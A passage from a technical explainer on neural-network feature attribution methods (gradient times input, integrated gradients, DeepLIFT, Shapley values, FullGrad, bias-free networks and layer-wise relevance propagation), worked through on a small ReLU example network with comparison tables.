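The opposite error occurs just above a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is 0 when x is below 10. At x = 10.01, it is 10.01 and the bias term is −10. The two terms correctly sum to the output, 0.01, but the attribution to x has jumped from 0 to 10.01 while the output has risen by only 0.01. The example network has a smaller jump at (1, 1), where h₃ switches on and the input terms change from 1 and 3 to 0 and 4.

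In a second DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues plotted importance scores for short stretches of DNA against how well each stretch matched a known pattern. The gradient times input scores rose abruptly at a certain match quality and hardly increased beyond it, so some weak matches got scores that were too high.

### Averaging slopes from a baseline

Saturation and threshold jumps both come from using the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses an average instead. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

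IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

All the features change together along this line, whereas a removal experiment changes only one. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) because multiplying each slope by that feature's total change and summing the products gives the rate at which f changes at each point, and integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in f. Software approximates the average gradient using a finite number of points.

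In the example network with a baseline of zeros, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 1). On the first third only h₂ is active, and the gradient is (−1, 1). On the last two thirds h₁ is also active, and the gradient is (1, 3). The average gradient is (0.33, 2.33), so integrated gradients gives 0.67 to x₁ and 2.33 to x₂. These add up to 3, the difference between the output at the input (2.5) and the output at the baseline (−0.5).

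*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) points out that shrinking the averaging range to the input itself gives gradient times input. In the example network, the range does not have to shrink that far, because any average that skips the first third of the line gives exactly 2 and 3.

DeepLIFT also uses average slopes but computes them one unit at a time. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline (Shrikumar and colleagues call it the reference), then divides the change in each unit's output by the change in its sum. These ratios, called multipliers, replace the ReLU slopes in the chain rule. For h₁, the sum goes from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The multiplier is 1 for h₂ and 0 for h₃. Multiplying through the layers gives x₁ a coefficient of 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 0.33 and x₂ a coefficient of 2 × 2/3 + 1 = 2.33, the same as before.

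The two methods agree because, with a single hidden layer, each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so its average slope equals its multiplier. They can differ in deeper networks because the chain rule does not hold for average slopes. Ancona and colleagues found that the methods' attributions usually correlate closely in practice, except in a recurrent network that multiplies signals together, where DeepLIFT's attributions no longer add up to the change in output.

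Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Consider these two:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks return the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives the attributions 1.5 and −0.5 for the upper network, and 2 and −1 for the lower one. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, since it depends only on the gradient of the function. Gradient times input also gives both networks the same attributions, 3 and −1.

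The multipliers described above follow DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, "RevealCancel", for inputs that have opposite effects on a unit. In the example network, x₂ raises the sum of h₃ by 1 and x₁ lowers it by 2. Under Rescale, h₃ contributes nothing because its output is 0 both at the baseline and at the input. RevealCancel averages the effect of x₂'s increase on h₃'s output without and with x₁'s decrease, then does the same for x₁'s decrease. This gives x₂ a share of 0.5 for raising h₃'s output and x₁ a share of −0.5 for lowering it.

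This is close in spirit to the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The Shapley value switches the features from baseline to actual value one by one and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The methods compare as follows at (2, 1):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Removal, one feature at a time | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
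| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.17 | 2.83 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

All of them give x₂ more credit than x₁, but the largest value for x₁ is twelve times the smallest. The methods disagree more when the output depends on the weaker of two signals. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients from zero gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line from zero to (1, 3). The Shapley value and RevealCancel give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. But if a model needs two DNA patterns at once, a user would want to see both. In the 2017 simulation, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally missed one of the two patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

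### What the baseline brings in

Averaging gradients between a baseline and the input makes the attribution depend on how the network behaves far from the input. In the example network, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from 0.67 and 2.33 to 1 and 3.

The choice of baseline is not obvious for language models. These models represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding, and an ordinary model never receives an embedding of zeros in training. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used a baseline of zeros and concluded that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models, though it can work when the path stays close to familiar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model trained to fill in masked tokens. The mask's embedding is a natural baseline for that model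 because training has taught the model to treat it as missing information.

Integrated gradients can also miss a feature's influence when the function is flat along the path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). If x₁ + x₂ is below 2 at both the input and the baseline, the function is zero along the straight line between them, and integrated gradients assigns zero to both features. These attributions correctly account for the difference in output, which is also zero, but they don't show that a large enough x₁ would activate the unit.

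Srinivas and Fleuret show that integrated gradients can even change its ranking of the features within one linear region. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three points, x₁ and x₂ have equal values and the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, so gradient times input attributes three times as much to x₁. Integrated gradients attributes more to x₂ at the point nearest the origin, because most of the path to that point runs through the region where the output is more sensitive to x₂.

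Their function drops to 0 when only one input exceeds 1, so no ReLU network can reproduce it exactly. But the effect also occurs without that jump. In the example network, (4, 1) and (8, 2) lie in the same region as (2, 1). Integrated gradients gives attributions of 2.4 and 2.6 at (4, 1), but 6.4 and 5.6 at (8, 2), so x₁ goes from having the smaller attribution to having the larger one. At (1, 0.5), also in that region, it gives x₁ an attribution of −0.33, although raising x₁ there raises the output.

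Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a method returning one number per feature cannot in general be complete and also depend only on the linear formula of the current region. With two features, that formula has three numbers (two slopes and a constant), which two attributions cannot fully represent. Gradient times input meets both conditions only when the bias contributions are included.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises the sign problem to methods that are both complete relative to a baseline and "linear". Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify. One can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution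 value by changing the model only away from the input. Without further assumptions about the model, one therefore cannot use the attribution to predict whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output any better than by guessing.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution methods could do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on real data and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. Local methods such as the plain gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but every method they tried was close to guessing on images. They prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, they advise running the model on the changed inputs.

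Following that advice takes a lot of computation when there are many things to remove. In language models, researchers often want the effect of replacing an internal component's value with the value it takes on another text, which requires a forward pass for each component. Gradient times input estimates this effect for every component with one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the two values by the derivative. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) warns that this estimate can be unreliable. Its method instead learns a ranking of components by training directly on the effects of replacing them. On a public benchmark that measures how well the top-ranked components preserve a model's answers, the method scored 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry, and it also beat gradient times input and integrated gradients in the paper's own comparison. It has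 an advantage on the benchmark because its training target is close to what the benchmark measures, but it was built to answer questions about removal.

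## Bias terms and where their share can go

At (2, 1), the inputs of the example network contribute 5 and the biases −2.5, so if a plot showed only the two input terms, they would add up to twice the output. One can report the bias contribution separately, divide it among the inputs, or avoid it by training a network without biases.

### How large the bias share is in trained networks

Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. This ruined the networks with batch normalisation. The six without it, including AlexNet and VGG-16, hardly changed, and only one lost more than 1% accuracy. A likely reason is that the constant in a batch normalisation layer includes the mean that the layer subtracts. Without that constant, later layers receive uncentred values, although they learned their weights on centred ones.

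The biases still affect the other six networks. Removing them multiplied all the class scores by roughly the same factor, which was always below 1. The classes kept their order, but the networks became less confident.

ResNet-50, a widely used network with batch normalisation, gave the correct class a score of 18.3 for a photograph of a gazelle. At many of its layers, the hidden values times their derivatives added up to a negative number, so the biases after those layers must have contributed more than the whole score.

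In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, so the gap between the two methods indicates how much the biases affect the attributions. Hesse and colleagues found that the mean relative gap on ImageNet was 79% for AlexNet, 98% for VGG-16 and 94% for a version of ResNet-50. VGG-16 has the largest gap even though its accuracy barely depends on its biases.

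The bias terms' share also changes with the input. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) studied denoisers, which take a noisy image and return a clean one, in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. Within a linear region, such a network computes Ay + b, where y is the noisy image, A is the Jacobian and b is the "net bias", with one number per output pixel. At the noise levels used in training, b was small and Ay made up most of the output. Beyond that range, b grew sharply and the networks denoised badly.

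### The split depends on where zero lies

Suppose someone records x₁ on a scale that reads 10 higher, so that 2 becomes 12. The network can compensate through its first-layer biases. Each one changes by −10 times the unit's weight on x₁, which turns −1, 1 and 0 into −11, −9 and 10. The sums before the ReLUs are then the same as before, and so are the gradient and the output. The decomposition is not:

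| Term | Original scale | Shifted scale |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 12 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Bias of h₁ | −2 | −22 |
| Bias of h₂ | −1 | 9 |
| Bias of h₃ | 0 | 0 |
| Output bias | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The biases now sum to −12.5, and x₁ has changed from the smaller input term to by far the larger one. The coefficients and the constant are unique only for a given input scale. For example, 20 °C is the same temperature as 293 K, and a model's prediction need not depend on which unit is used, but the contribution of temperature is almost fifteen times larger in kelvin.

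In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether explanations change when the biases offset a constant shift in the input. They trained a ReLU network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions. They argue that an explanation that reflects only what the model does should therefore be the same for both, and they call this requirement "input invariance".

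Gradient heatmaps passed the test, but gradient times input heatmaps failed. With gradient times input, the black background gets no share on the first scale because its pixels are 0. On the second scale, the background is −1 and pure white pixels are 0, so the background gets a share and the whitest parts of the digit get none.

The shift can differ from pixel to pixel, which allows deliberate manipulation. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and chose a shift intended to make the cat appear in the heatmap of a particular digit. In the example network, adding 1 to x₁ and subtracting ⅓ from x₂ swaps the two input terms, from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2. Even the total of the biases stays at −2.5, so the change can't be detected from the sums.

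Whether integrated gradients gives the same attributions after an input shift depends on its baseline. With a baseline of zeros, it gives 0.67 and 2.33 on the original scale of the example network but −9.40 and 1.40 on the shifted one. Moving the baseline to (10, 0) along with the data restores the original values. On MNIST, a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, also gave identical heatmaps for both networks. The heatmaps differed when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern instead of a constant, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original black one.

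One reply is that some inputs have a natural zero. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for object recognition and, more debatably, a vector of zeros for text. In DNA data, a 0 commonly means that a letter is absent from a position, and it would be unnatural to code absence as 10. Where zero means that nothing is there, only the original contributions have a sensible interpretation, not the shifted ones. But many inputs have no natural zero, and where one exists, preprocessing often moves it. Image classifiers commonly receive pixels with the dataset's average colour subtracted, so zero means the average colour, not black.

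The reference can also be made explicit. For any reference point r, the formula of the current region can be rearranged as

f(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + c

where c is the value of that formula at r. Gradient times input uses r = 0. On the shifted scale, r = (10, 0) gives back the terms 2 and 3 and the constant −2.5. The split is therefore well defined once someone states r, but the network itself does not determine r.

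### Why one number per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the constant cannot simply disappear into the input attributions without some loss. Their argument has three premises:

1. The explanation consists of one number per input feature, so D numbers for D features.
2. Within a linear region, where the network computes wx + b, these numbers stay constant and depend only on w and b. They call this "weak dependence".
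3. The explanation is complete, in the loose sense that one fixed rule can recover f(x) from the D numbers and the input, whatever the network.

The second premise applies to the numbers before they are multiplied by the input. For a network without biases, the gradient satisfies all three premises, and the rule in the third is to multiply each gradient component by the matching component of x and add the products.

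The premises conflict when the network has biases. The region's formula then has D + 1 parameters, the D entries of w plus b. If the explanation has only D numbers, two different formulas must share the same explanation. For instance, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 and x₁ + 3x₂ + 7 have the same gradient, (1, 3). The rule would have to return the values of both formulas from the same numbers at every point of the region, which is impossible because the formulas differ.

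The counting step is sound if the explanation has to vary continuously with w and b, but the proof doesn't state this assumption. Without it, D numbers could in principle hold D + 1 parameters, because one number can encode two, for example by alternating their digits. Such an encoding isn't continuous, since a slight change in the parameters can change it by a large amount.

NeurIPS 2019 reviewers questioned the other two properties, completeness and weak dependence. One pointed out that a rule that ignores the explanation and returns f(x) would make any explanation complete. The published definition excludes this by requiring a single rule that works for all networks and uses the explanation. Another reviewer doubted that weak dependence is desirable, since it makes explanations change abruptly at the borders between regions.

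The second objection is more serious. Linear regions in trained networks are tiny, as Lee and colleagues found on MNIST, so constancy within a region is a weak guarantee, and giving it up loses less than the theorem might suggest. Integrated gradients gives up constancy but keeps completeness.

Srinivas and Fleuret drop the first premise instead. Their "full-gradient" representation satisfies the other two by keeping both the gradient and a separate contribution for every bias.

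The extra terms also reflect parameter changes that do not affect the gradient. Raising the output bias of the example network from 0.5 to 100 raises the output from 2.5 to 102. Gradient times input remains 2 and 3, and only the output bias term changes. More generally, the full-gradient representation responds to every parameter that affects the function. However, it fails the input-shift test because the bias of h₁ contributes −2 on one scale and −22 on the other.

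The main drawback is the number of terms. A large network can have tens of thousands of biases, and many more when a convolution's single bias counts separately at each position. One NeurIPS reviewer placed the representation somewhere between an explanation of the input and a list of every neuron's activity, and noted that most uses seem to require an explanation of the input.

### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad uses the layout of convolutional networks to turn these terms into one picture. A convolution adds the same bias at every position, but the derivative of the output differs between positions, so the bias contributions of one channel form a small map. Each value in this map belongs to a unit that takes its input from a patch of the image, so one can draw the value there.

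The method starts with the map of gradient times input and the bias map of every channel in every convolutional layer. It takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image, and adds up all the maps:

FullGrad(x) = ψ(x · ∂f/∂x) + Σ ψ(bias contributions of one channel)

Here ψ stands for the three processing steps, and the sum runs over all channels.

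The result no longer adds up to the output. Taking absolute values alone would turn the example network's terms into 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0.5, which total 8.5 instead of 2.5. Rescaling then removes differences in size between maps, so a channel whose contributions range from 0 to 0.01 counts as much as one whose contributions range from 0 to 10. FullGrad also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the map as approximate for these reasons. Their theorem applies to the map because it again has one number per pixel.

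Keeping the signs creates a different problem, which a NeurIPS reviewer illustrated with y = 10 − ReLU(b − x). With b = 5 and x = 3, the output is 8, and the terms are 3 for x, −5 for b and 10 for the constant. Raising x raises y, but drawing the −5 at the position of x would make x seem to lower y. Whether to keep signs depends on the task. Srinivas and Fleuret found that signed maps worked better for choosing which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3, while absolute values worked better in their main tests on photographs.

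Another reviewer asked whether merging a batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it changes the result. This merger is routine and leaves the network's function unchanged. It also leaves the exact sum unchanged, because two bias terms at the same position, say 3 and −2, become a single term of 1. But FullGrad takes absolute values before adding the terms, which gives 5 before the merger and 1 after it, even without the rescaling.

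Grabska-Barwińska questions whether FullGrad's usefulness comes from the biases. She replaced the bias contributions with those of the hidden values and got better maps in her tests, so she credits the method's success to combining many layers. She also observes that deeper layers usually have more channels and coarser maps, so adding one map per channel favours coarse detail.

### Giving the biases back to the inputs

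Some methods divide the bias terms among the input features. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) argue in *Bias Also Matters* that biases deserve attention because they contribute noticeably to whether a network's predictions are correct. Their algorithm, "bias backpropagation", starts at the output layer, assigns that layer's bias to the units that feed into it, adds the bias of the layer below, and repeats this down to the inputs. Together with the gradient, the result recovers the network's local linear formula, with the constant divided among the features.

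The difficulty is choosing how to divide it. Three simple rules, applied to the total of −2.5 in the example network, give three different answers. The last two columns show what happens when x₁ moves to the scale that reads 10 higher:

| Treatment of the biases | x₁ | x₂ | x₁, shifted | x₂, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Divided equally | 0.75 | 1.75 | 5.75 | −3.25 |
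| In proportion to the input terms | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to the gradient | 1.375 | 1.125 | 8.875 | −6.375 |

In the last three rows, the attributions add up to 2.5 on both scales, so these rules are complete. They differ on which input matters more, and none of them passes the input-shift test.

Dividing the constant among the inputs is equivalent to choosing a reference point. An equal division gives each input a share of −1.25, which has the same effect as measuring x₁ from 1.25 and x₂ from about 0.42 instead of from 0. No constant remains because the region's formula equals zero at that point. The formula equals zero at infinitely many other points too, and each gives a different division. Completeness does not justify choosing one over another, so a rule needs some other justification for its reference point.

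In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) keep the biases as a separate component by default. They study networks for self-driving cars that combine several sensors, such as a camera and a radar, to find out how much each sensor contributes. Their method runs the network twice. The first pass records what each activation function did, which for a ReLU is a 0 or a 1. The second pass holds these values fixed and carries separate components for the camera, the radar and the biases through every layer.

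Treating x₁ as the camera and x₂ as the radar shows how this works in the example network:

| | Camera | Radar | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| h₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The last row contains the same numbers as before, but the calculation runs forwards, so it shows the components at every layer and for every output at once. This is practical with two or three sensors, but much less so with thousands of pixels.

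In a batch normalisation layer, each component has a switch that controls whether it receives the layer's constant. By default, only the switch for the biases is on. Park and colleagues also test other ways of splitting the biases, a choice that also arises in layer-wise relevance propagation. Keeping the constants out of the sensor components has a clear benefit here, because the network adds them whatever the camera records and they therefore carry no information from it.

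### Training without biases

If a network has no biases, there is nothing to divide. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them and measured top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct class is among the five with the highest scores:

| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% |

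The largest loss is 1.44 percentage points. Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank the biases of trained networks to zero while retraining the weights to reproduce the original outputs. VGG-16 recovered fully. ResNet-50 kept more than 99% of its performance, although it had failed when she zeroed its biases all at once. For the gazelle photograph, the contributions at each of ResNet-50's layers then added up to the new score, 20.2. Her best heatmaps did not improve, though, and she concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

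Scaling the input of a bias-free network only scales its output. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight line from zero to the image, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. Scaling the input also keeps the class scores in the same order. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the contrast of the ImageNet images. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, but the bias-free version's did not change.

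Even in a network without biases, an input's contribution can differ from the change in output when that input is set to zero. For example, a bias-free network can compute the larger of two positive numbers as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 2) the output is 3, and gradient times input assigns all of it to x₁. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the larger number is then x₂ = 2.

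A network without bias terms also cannot learn some functions. It always outputs 0 for an all-zeros input, so a bias-free classifier gives every class the same probability there. It also cannot respond only when a single input exceeds 10, because that threshold would have to move when the input is scaled. Hesse and colleagues advise checking how removing the bias terms affects accuracy in each new application. They add that features with values near zero tend to get small attributions, which can be misleading if a dark pixel is important.

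A bias-free network also cannot compensate for a constant offset in its inputs, so whoever trains one has to decide beforehand which input value counts as zero.

### What bias-free networks have been good for

Mohan and colleagues improved four types of image denoiser by removing their biases. The ordinary versions all failed at noise levels outside their training range, while the bias-free versions continued to work. One pair was trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. At a standard deviation of 90, the bias-free network still matched the best methods of the time, while the ordinary one did poorly.

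Scaling helps explain this. Dividing an image with a noise level of 90 by nine gives a fainter image with a noise level of 10, which is within the training range. A bias-free network's output for the original image must be nine times its output for the fainter one.

Each row of a denoiser's Jacobian corresponds to one output pixel. In a network without biases, the row contains the exact weights that the network used to compute that denoised pixel from all the noisy ones. Mohan and colleagues found that these weights average nearby pixels, cover a wider area when there is more noise, and avoid averaging across edges. The networks had learned this behaviour from data, though engineers had been designing filters with it by hand for decades.

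Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, break the Jacobian down further into eigenvectors (patterns that the matrix only rescales) and eigenvalues (the rescaling factors). The denoiser keeps patterns with a factor near 1 and erases those with a factor near 0. The patterns they found are waves that follow the contours of the image and fill its uniform areas. They propose that a built-in preference for such patterns helps explain why two denoisers trained on separate sets of 100,000 face photographs learned almost the same function.

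Their description assumes that the Jacobian is symmetric, which they say is approximately true of trained denoisers. It was not true of the network in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026). The size of the difference between that network's Jacobian and its transpose was 0.93 times the size of the Jacobian, and this ratio would be 0 for a symmetric matrix. The output is still exactly the Jacobian times the input, but we cannot simply interpret this multiplication as keeping or erasing a set of perpendicular patterns.

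The same network supports the earlier finding about noise, since it still removed noise at 3.1 times the highest level it had trained on. In standard tests, it scored about 0.3 to 1.7 decibels below much larger networks, but Markou did not train a version with biases, so this gap does not measure the effect of removing them. Adding just one layer normalisation broke the scaling property, raising the relative scaling error from practically zero to about 0.9.

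Biologists at the research company Arcadia Science have used bias-free networks to interpret maps made with UMAP, a popular method for plotting data in two dimensions so that similar points lie close together. These maps often show clear clusters but not which features produced them. In *From black box to glass box* (2025), the biologists trained a bias-free ReLU network to place bone marrow cells on such a map according to their gene activity. The Jacobian then gives each gene's contribution to each cell's position.

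Zero is a reasonable choice here. Gene activities are measured relative to their average over the dataset, so the network places an average cell at the origin. A gene's contribution describes how it moves a cell away from that point. A very active gene contributes nothing if it is equally active in the average cell, which suits a map meant to show differences. Arcadia Science (2026) has since released the method as a Python package.

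A companion study, Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025), trained a network to predict traits from genetic variants in simulated data, where the true effects were known. Golden, Sandler and York summarise the results in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025). Averaging the Jacobian over all test cases accurately recovered each variant's separate effect. Averaging it for each combination of two variants recovered their interactions, where the effect of one depends on the other. They report that holding the biases at zero did not reduce the network's performance.

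## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its equivalence to gradient times input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also writes a network's output as a sum of contributions. It divides the output score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, and continues down to the inputs. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) stress in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* that LRP does not use gradients, but in a ReLU network the basic version of LRP gives the same numbers as gradient times input.

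### The algorithm

A unit's relevance is the share of the output that LRP assigns to it. LRP starts by assigning the whole output, 2.5 in the example network, to the output unit.

The next step uses the sums from the forward pass. Unit j adds up its weighted inputs and its bias to get zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of unit i in the layer below and wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues, also known as LRP-0 or the z-rule, divides unit j's relevance in proportion to the terms of this sum. A unit usually feeds into several others, so its own relevance is the total of what it receives from all of them:

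Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In the example network, the terms of the output sum are 4, −2, 0 and the bias of 0.5. They make up 160%, −80%, 0% and 20% of 2.5, so h₁ gets a relevance of 4, h₂ gets −2, h₃ gets 0 and the output bias gets 0.5. Applying the rule again to the hidden units gives:

| Unit | Sum | Relevance | To x₁ | To x₂ | To the unit's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 4 | 2/2 × 4 = 4 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | −1/2 × 4 = −2 |
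| h₂ | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 | 2/2 × (−2) = −2 | −1/2 × (−2) = 1 | 1/2 × (−2) = −1 |
| h₃ | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

The inputs receive 2 and 3, as with gradient times input, and each bias also receives the same amount as before. The second row shows how signs can change as relevance passes from the output to the inputs. x₂ lowers h₂, and h₂ lowers the output, so the relevance that x₂ receives from h₂ is positive.

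Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints rather than by this formula. Total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer (conservation), and each unit must pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives. Many rules meet these constraints, including several that treat positive and negative terms differently, so LRP is a family of methods.

The basic rule conserves relevance only if the share assigned to the biases is counted. According to Bach and colleagues, the inputs of unit j together receive its relevance times (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). For h₂ this factor is 0.5, so the bias receives half of the relevance. For h₁ it is 1.5, so the inputs receive 6, although h₁ has a relevance of 4, and the bias receives −2. *Playing the network backward*, a 2026 paper, describes relevance as conserved except for the share that biases and stabilisers absorb.

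Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input relevances add up to the logit only if all the biases are zero, so one can test an LRP program by setting the biases to zero and checking the total against the logit. Without its biases, the example network outputs 5, and LRP still gives the inputs relevances of 2 and 3.

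### Why the two methods agree

The 2016 proof by Shrikumar and colleagues works by showing that the denominators cancel. Consider the relevance that reaches x₁ through h₁. The weight from x₁ to h₁ is 1, and the weight from h₁ to y is 2, so this relevance is

(x₁ · 1 / h₁) · (h₁ · 2 / y) · y

The first fraction divides by h₁, since an active unit's value equals its sum, and the second multiplies by h₁. The h₁ terms cancel, as do the y terms, leaving the input times the weights along the path, x₁ · 1 · 2 = 4. The path through h₂ gives x₁ · 1 · (−1) = −2, and the path through h₃ gives 0 because h₃ is inactive. The three paths sum to x₁ · (2 − 1) = 2, where (2 − 1) is the derivative of y with respect to x₁.

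Kindermans and colleagues extend the argument to any depth by induction. Suppose that the relevance of every unit j in some layer equals aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is y and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. For the layer below, the basic rule then gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂y/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, so it equals the ReLU's slope. (Both are undefined when zⱼ = 0.) The product wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) is therefore the derivative of aⱼ with respect to aᵢ. By the chain rule, the whole sum is ∂y/∂aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ. Repeating this step down to the inputs gives each input xᵢ the relevance xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ.

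Kindermans and colleagues treat biases as weights on constant inputs, so the proof covers them too. It also covers max pooling, because LRP passes all relevance to the largest value in a patch, which is the only one with a nonzero derivative.

The proof depends on these conditions:

- **Activations.** Each activation function must output its input times its slope, as ReLU and leaky ReLU do. Shrikumar and colleagues ask only for piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad because it admits the capped ReLU.
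- **Biases.** The denominators must include the biases, along with any constants from batch normalisation.
- **Stabiliser.** Any number added to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero must be negligible.
- **Starting value.** The output unit's relevance must equal its value before any sigmoid or softmax. If the example's logit of 2.5 went through a sigmoid and LRP started from the resulting probability, 0.92, every relevance would be 0.37 times as large.

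### The epsilon stabiliser

The basic rule divides by zⱼ, so the shares become enormous when a unit's terms nearly cancel. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues move the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

This is the epsilon rule, or ε-LRP, where the sign of zⱼ counts as +1 when zⱼ is zero. The stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance, and it absorbs a larger share when a unit's sum is closer to zero. With ε = 0.1, a unit with a sum of 2 passes on about 95% of its relevance, including the bias's share, while a unit with a sum of 0.1 passes on half. In the example network, the input relevances fall from 2 and 3 to 1.83 and 2.75. With a very large ε, almost no relevance reaches the inputs.

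Gradient times input needs no stabiliser because it never divides by the sums. Shrikumar and colleagues note that it gives the exact result the epsilon rule approaches as ε shrinks to zero.

When a sum is exactly zero, however, the epsilon rule does not approach gradient times input as ε shrinks. If the example's output bias were −2 instead of 0.5, the output would be 0 and the basic rule would divide by zero. The epsilon rule would start with a relevance of 0 and so assign 0 to every input, however small ε is. Gradient times input would still give 2 and 3, with −5 from the biases. The value of ε is therefore negligible only if it is small compared with the sums in the network.

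Some researchers choose a larger ε. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied LRP with ε = 0.1 to a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour. The importance scores resembled gradient times input, but the paper describes the redistribution as smoother because the stabiliser damps units with small sums.

Binder and colleagues compared ε values of 0.01, 1 and 100 on two large photograph collections, ImageNet and MIT Places. They gave random colours to the pixels that LRP ranked highest and measured how quickly the class score fell. It fell fastest with ε = 1, so on this test LRP identified the important pixels better with a stabiliser large enough to change the result than with a tiny one.

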